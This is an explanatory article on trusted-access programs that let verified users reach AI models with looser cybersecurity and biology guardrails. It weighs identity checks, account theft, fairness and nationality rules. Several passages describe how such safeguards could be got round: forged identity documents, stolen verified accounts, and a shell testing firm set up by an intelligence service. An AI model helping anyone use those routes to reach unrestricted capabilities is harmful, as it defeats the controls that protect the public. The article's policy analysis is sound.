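OpenAI began its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists early members, mostly large banks and technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia.

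In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanded Daybreak, which is now the name for the whole scheme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates from every leading developer's models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare among the companies that joined to protect their customers.

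Daybreak has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models. Red adds the specialised cyber models and allows authorised attacks. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that confirms the account's owner is signing in. Only organisations can apply for Red. After approval, Daybreak stays off until someone turns it on, so a member's everyday requests go through the standard safeguards.

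OpenAI split the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September, after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The public version kept the standard safeguards, while a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI wouldn't name the testers, but told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

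That had not happened by late November. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue members still get Astra with the same safeguards as the public, and only Red members get fewer refusals. The same rule applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital's security team with Blue access can use Astra with the public's guardrails or switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol, which refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue members as well. By contrast, Anthropic's lowest tier relaxes the guardrails on the company's strongest model too.

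### Access for biologists

Professional biologists have waited longer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to give a small number of researchers a version that kept the security guardrails but not the biology and chemistry ones. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program was still invite-only at the beginning of September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Anthropic wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had developed the scheme with the US government and expected to open enrolment soon. By November researchers could apply. Members get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology guardrails, whereas the June plan was to remove those guardrails completely.

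OpenAI's equivalent, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

How much a scientist gains from membership depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks done on a computer, the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so someone who mainly analyses data loses very little by staying unverified. The loss is much larger for someone who designs molecules, because the public model still falls back to a weaker one for that work.

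Biology calls for more caution because a company can often repair a software flaw within days, but nobody can make people immune to a newly released virus that quickly. Anthropic also worries about governments with secret weapons programmes, which can make dangerous research look ordinary. A national laboratory with a real address and qualified staff would pass most identity checks.

### Sending out the repair and keeping the model

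Anthropic has also tried sharing Mythos' skills without deciding whom to trust with the model. In August it connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the risk comes from people who can steer the model directly. It is building Mythos into other security companies' products on the same principle, and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

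This could suit Maria, the baker with the flaw in her login page, better than applying to become a trusted user. She has no security team or record of reporting flaws, and she only wants the login page fixed. Claude Security is limited to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, but she could buy a scan from a firm that uses one of these products.

The arrangement is safer than open access but not harmless. If the man with the stolen copy of Maria's code could get it scanned, he could use the list of flaws to plan an attack. He would still have to write the attack himself and go through a business account that someone can trace.

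### False identities and stolen accounts

Identity checks may fail. *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a survey by PYMNTS and the identity-checking company Trulioo, in which 58% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue reported AI-generated documents or deepfake attacks in the previous year. Trulioo sells protection against such fakes, and the figure includes failed attacks. Still, a selfie and a photo of a passport are weaker evidence of identity than they used to be.

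A patient attacker could qualify for Red Team Access without faking anything. A small testing firm is eligible if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. An intelligence service could set up a firm like that. Anthropic also relies on applicants' own attestations for some of the security requirements.

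A stolen verified account carries more risk than a stolen public one because it has fewer guardrails, and the total risk grows as more users are verified. If thieves took over one verified account in a thousand each year, a scheme covering 200 organisations with 25 users each would lose five accounts a year, and one with ten times as many users would lose fifty.

Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI turns off password logins for individual Daybreak members, so a thief can't get in with a password typed into a fake page. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace, at least every seven days, the API keys that connect their software to the model, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December, it stops accepting these keys for that tier. If an organisation has more users than seats in the higher tiers on Anthropic's developer platform, all its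 workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

Record-keeping is harder to settle because a defender's conversations may contain details of flaws that nobody has repaired yet, which gives a bank good reason not to leave them with an AI company for 30 days. Anthropic lets organisations with an existing exemption join without storing data, and plans to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage while automated checks still run. Until then, exempt members have fewer guardrails and leave fewer records, so misuse in those organisations would be harder to trace.

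There is no public record of how often any of this has failed. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't reported how many members they have expelled or how many approved accounts have been hijacked. Nobody has confirmed the White House's reported suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. But the dispute with officials over Glasswing's membership list shows that even a few hundred members can be hard to track.

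### People without the right papers

Large companies find it easiest to qualify because they have compliance staff, annual reports and certified testers, and they already pay for the right plan. Individuals can't apply for the top tiers. Help Net Security reports that even for Defense Access, individual researchers need a record of reporting vulnerabilities, so students who don't have one yet can't use that tier to build it.

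Anthropic can reply that its rules offer several routes to access. A one-person testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Individuals can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary Pro plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Since September, anyone has been able to ask the public model to look for flaws in source code. These options improve on the rules in June, when a lone researcher had no way to apply for Mythos. How well they work depends on how many applicants are approved, and Anthropic's rules don't give an approval rate.

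Foreign users have a different problem, because the US government helps choose the members of the top tier. A European team that tests power grids, for example, needs a foreign government's cooperation to use the least restricted version. Anthropic says most such organisations don't need that tier because Defense Access covers their work. But in June the US government showed how quickly it can exclude foreign members.

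### The power to choose researchers

A company that runs a trusted access scheme decides who may do certain kinds of research with the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no independent appeal.

In biology, Anthropic may also be judging its own competitors. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, describes a laboratory that Anthropic has built in the San Francisco Bay Area and the company's plans to start developing drugs. A small biotech company that applies for Mythos would have to describe its research to a possible rival. Anthropic said that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery and that it wants to work on diseases that traditional companies find unprofitable,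 which would limit the overlap. There is no evidence that Anthropic has turned down a competitor, but an outside reviewer would make it easier to believe that it hasn't.

*Know Your Scientist* suggests relying more on universities and research institutes, which already check the people they hire and review the safety of their experiments. This would take some power away from AI companies, but it wouldn't help scientists who work outside an institution.

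Verification also gives governments power. The South China Morning Post reported that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, it shared their details with the authorities. A researcher who criticises the government might reasonably hesitate to join a scheme if officials see the list of members.

The news site Forkast also objects that closed models face strict rules while nobody controls open ones. Evo 2, a model that works with genetic code, is free to download. Denying an honest biologist access to Mythos therefore protects people only from what Mythos can do that Evo 2 and similar models can't. Anthropic maintains that this difference is large, because its tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious researcher help unavailable anywhere else.

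This is unfair, but a single setting for everyone would be worse for most of the people who now complain about it. A strict setting would still block the small firm and would also block the hospital's security team, while a loose one would give criminals the same help as both. A better remedy is to publish approval rates by country and size of organisation, give reasons for refusals and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

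### The problem of nationality

In June, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Its new verification scheme would solve only part of that problem.

An individual applicant can prove his identity with a passport or a driver's licence, but American states also issue licences to foreign residents. After an organisation joins, its administrator can add team members without a new application, and the published rules don't require them to state their citizenship. If the same order arrived today, Anthropic would know the identity or employer of many Mythos users, but it would still have to find out which were American.

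The company would have to check every Fable user. It could ask them all for a passport, but that would seriously intrude on their privacy, and Americans without passports would lose access along with foreigners. Even a perfect check would be a poor filter for misuse, since it would admit American criminals and exclude harmless foreigners.

In its letter of 26 June, the government avoided the question by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic only needed to know which organisation an account belonged to. That works for a hundred institutions with contracts and administrators, but it doesn't help individual subscribers, such as a French student in Boston who pays for her own account.
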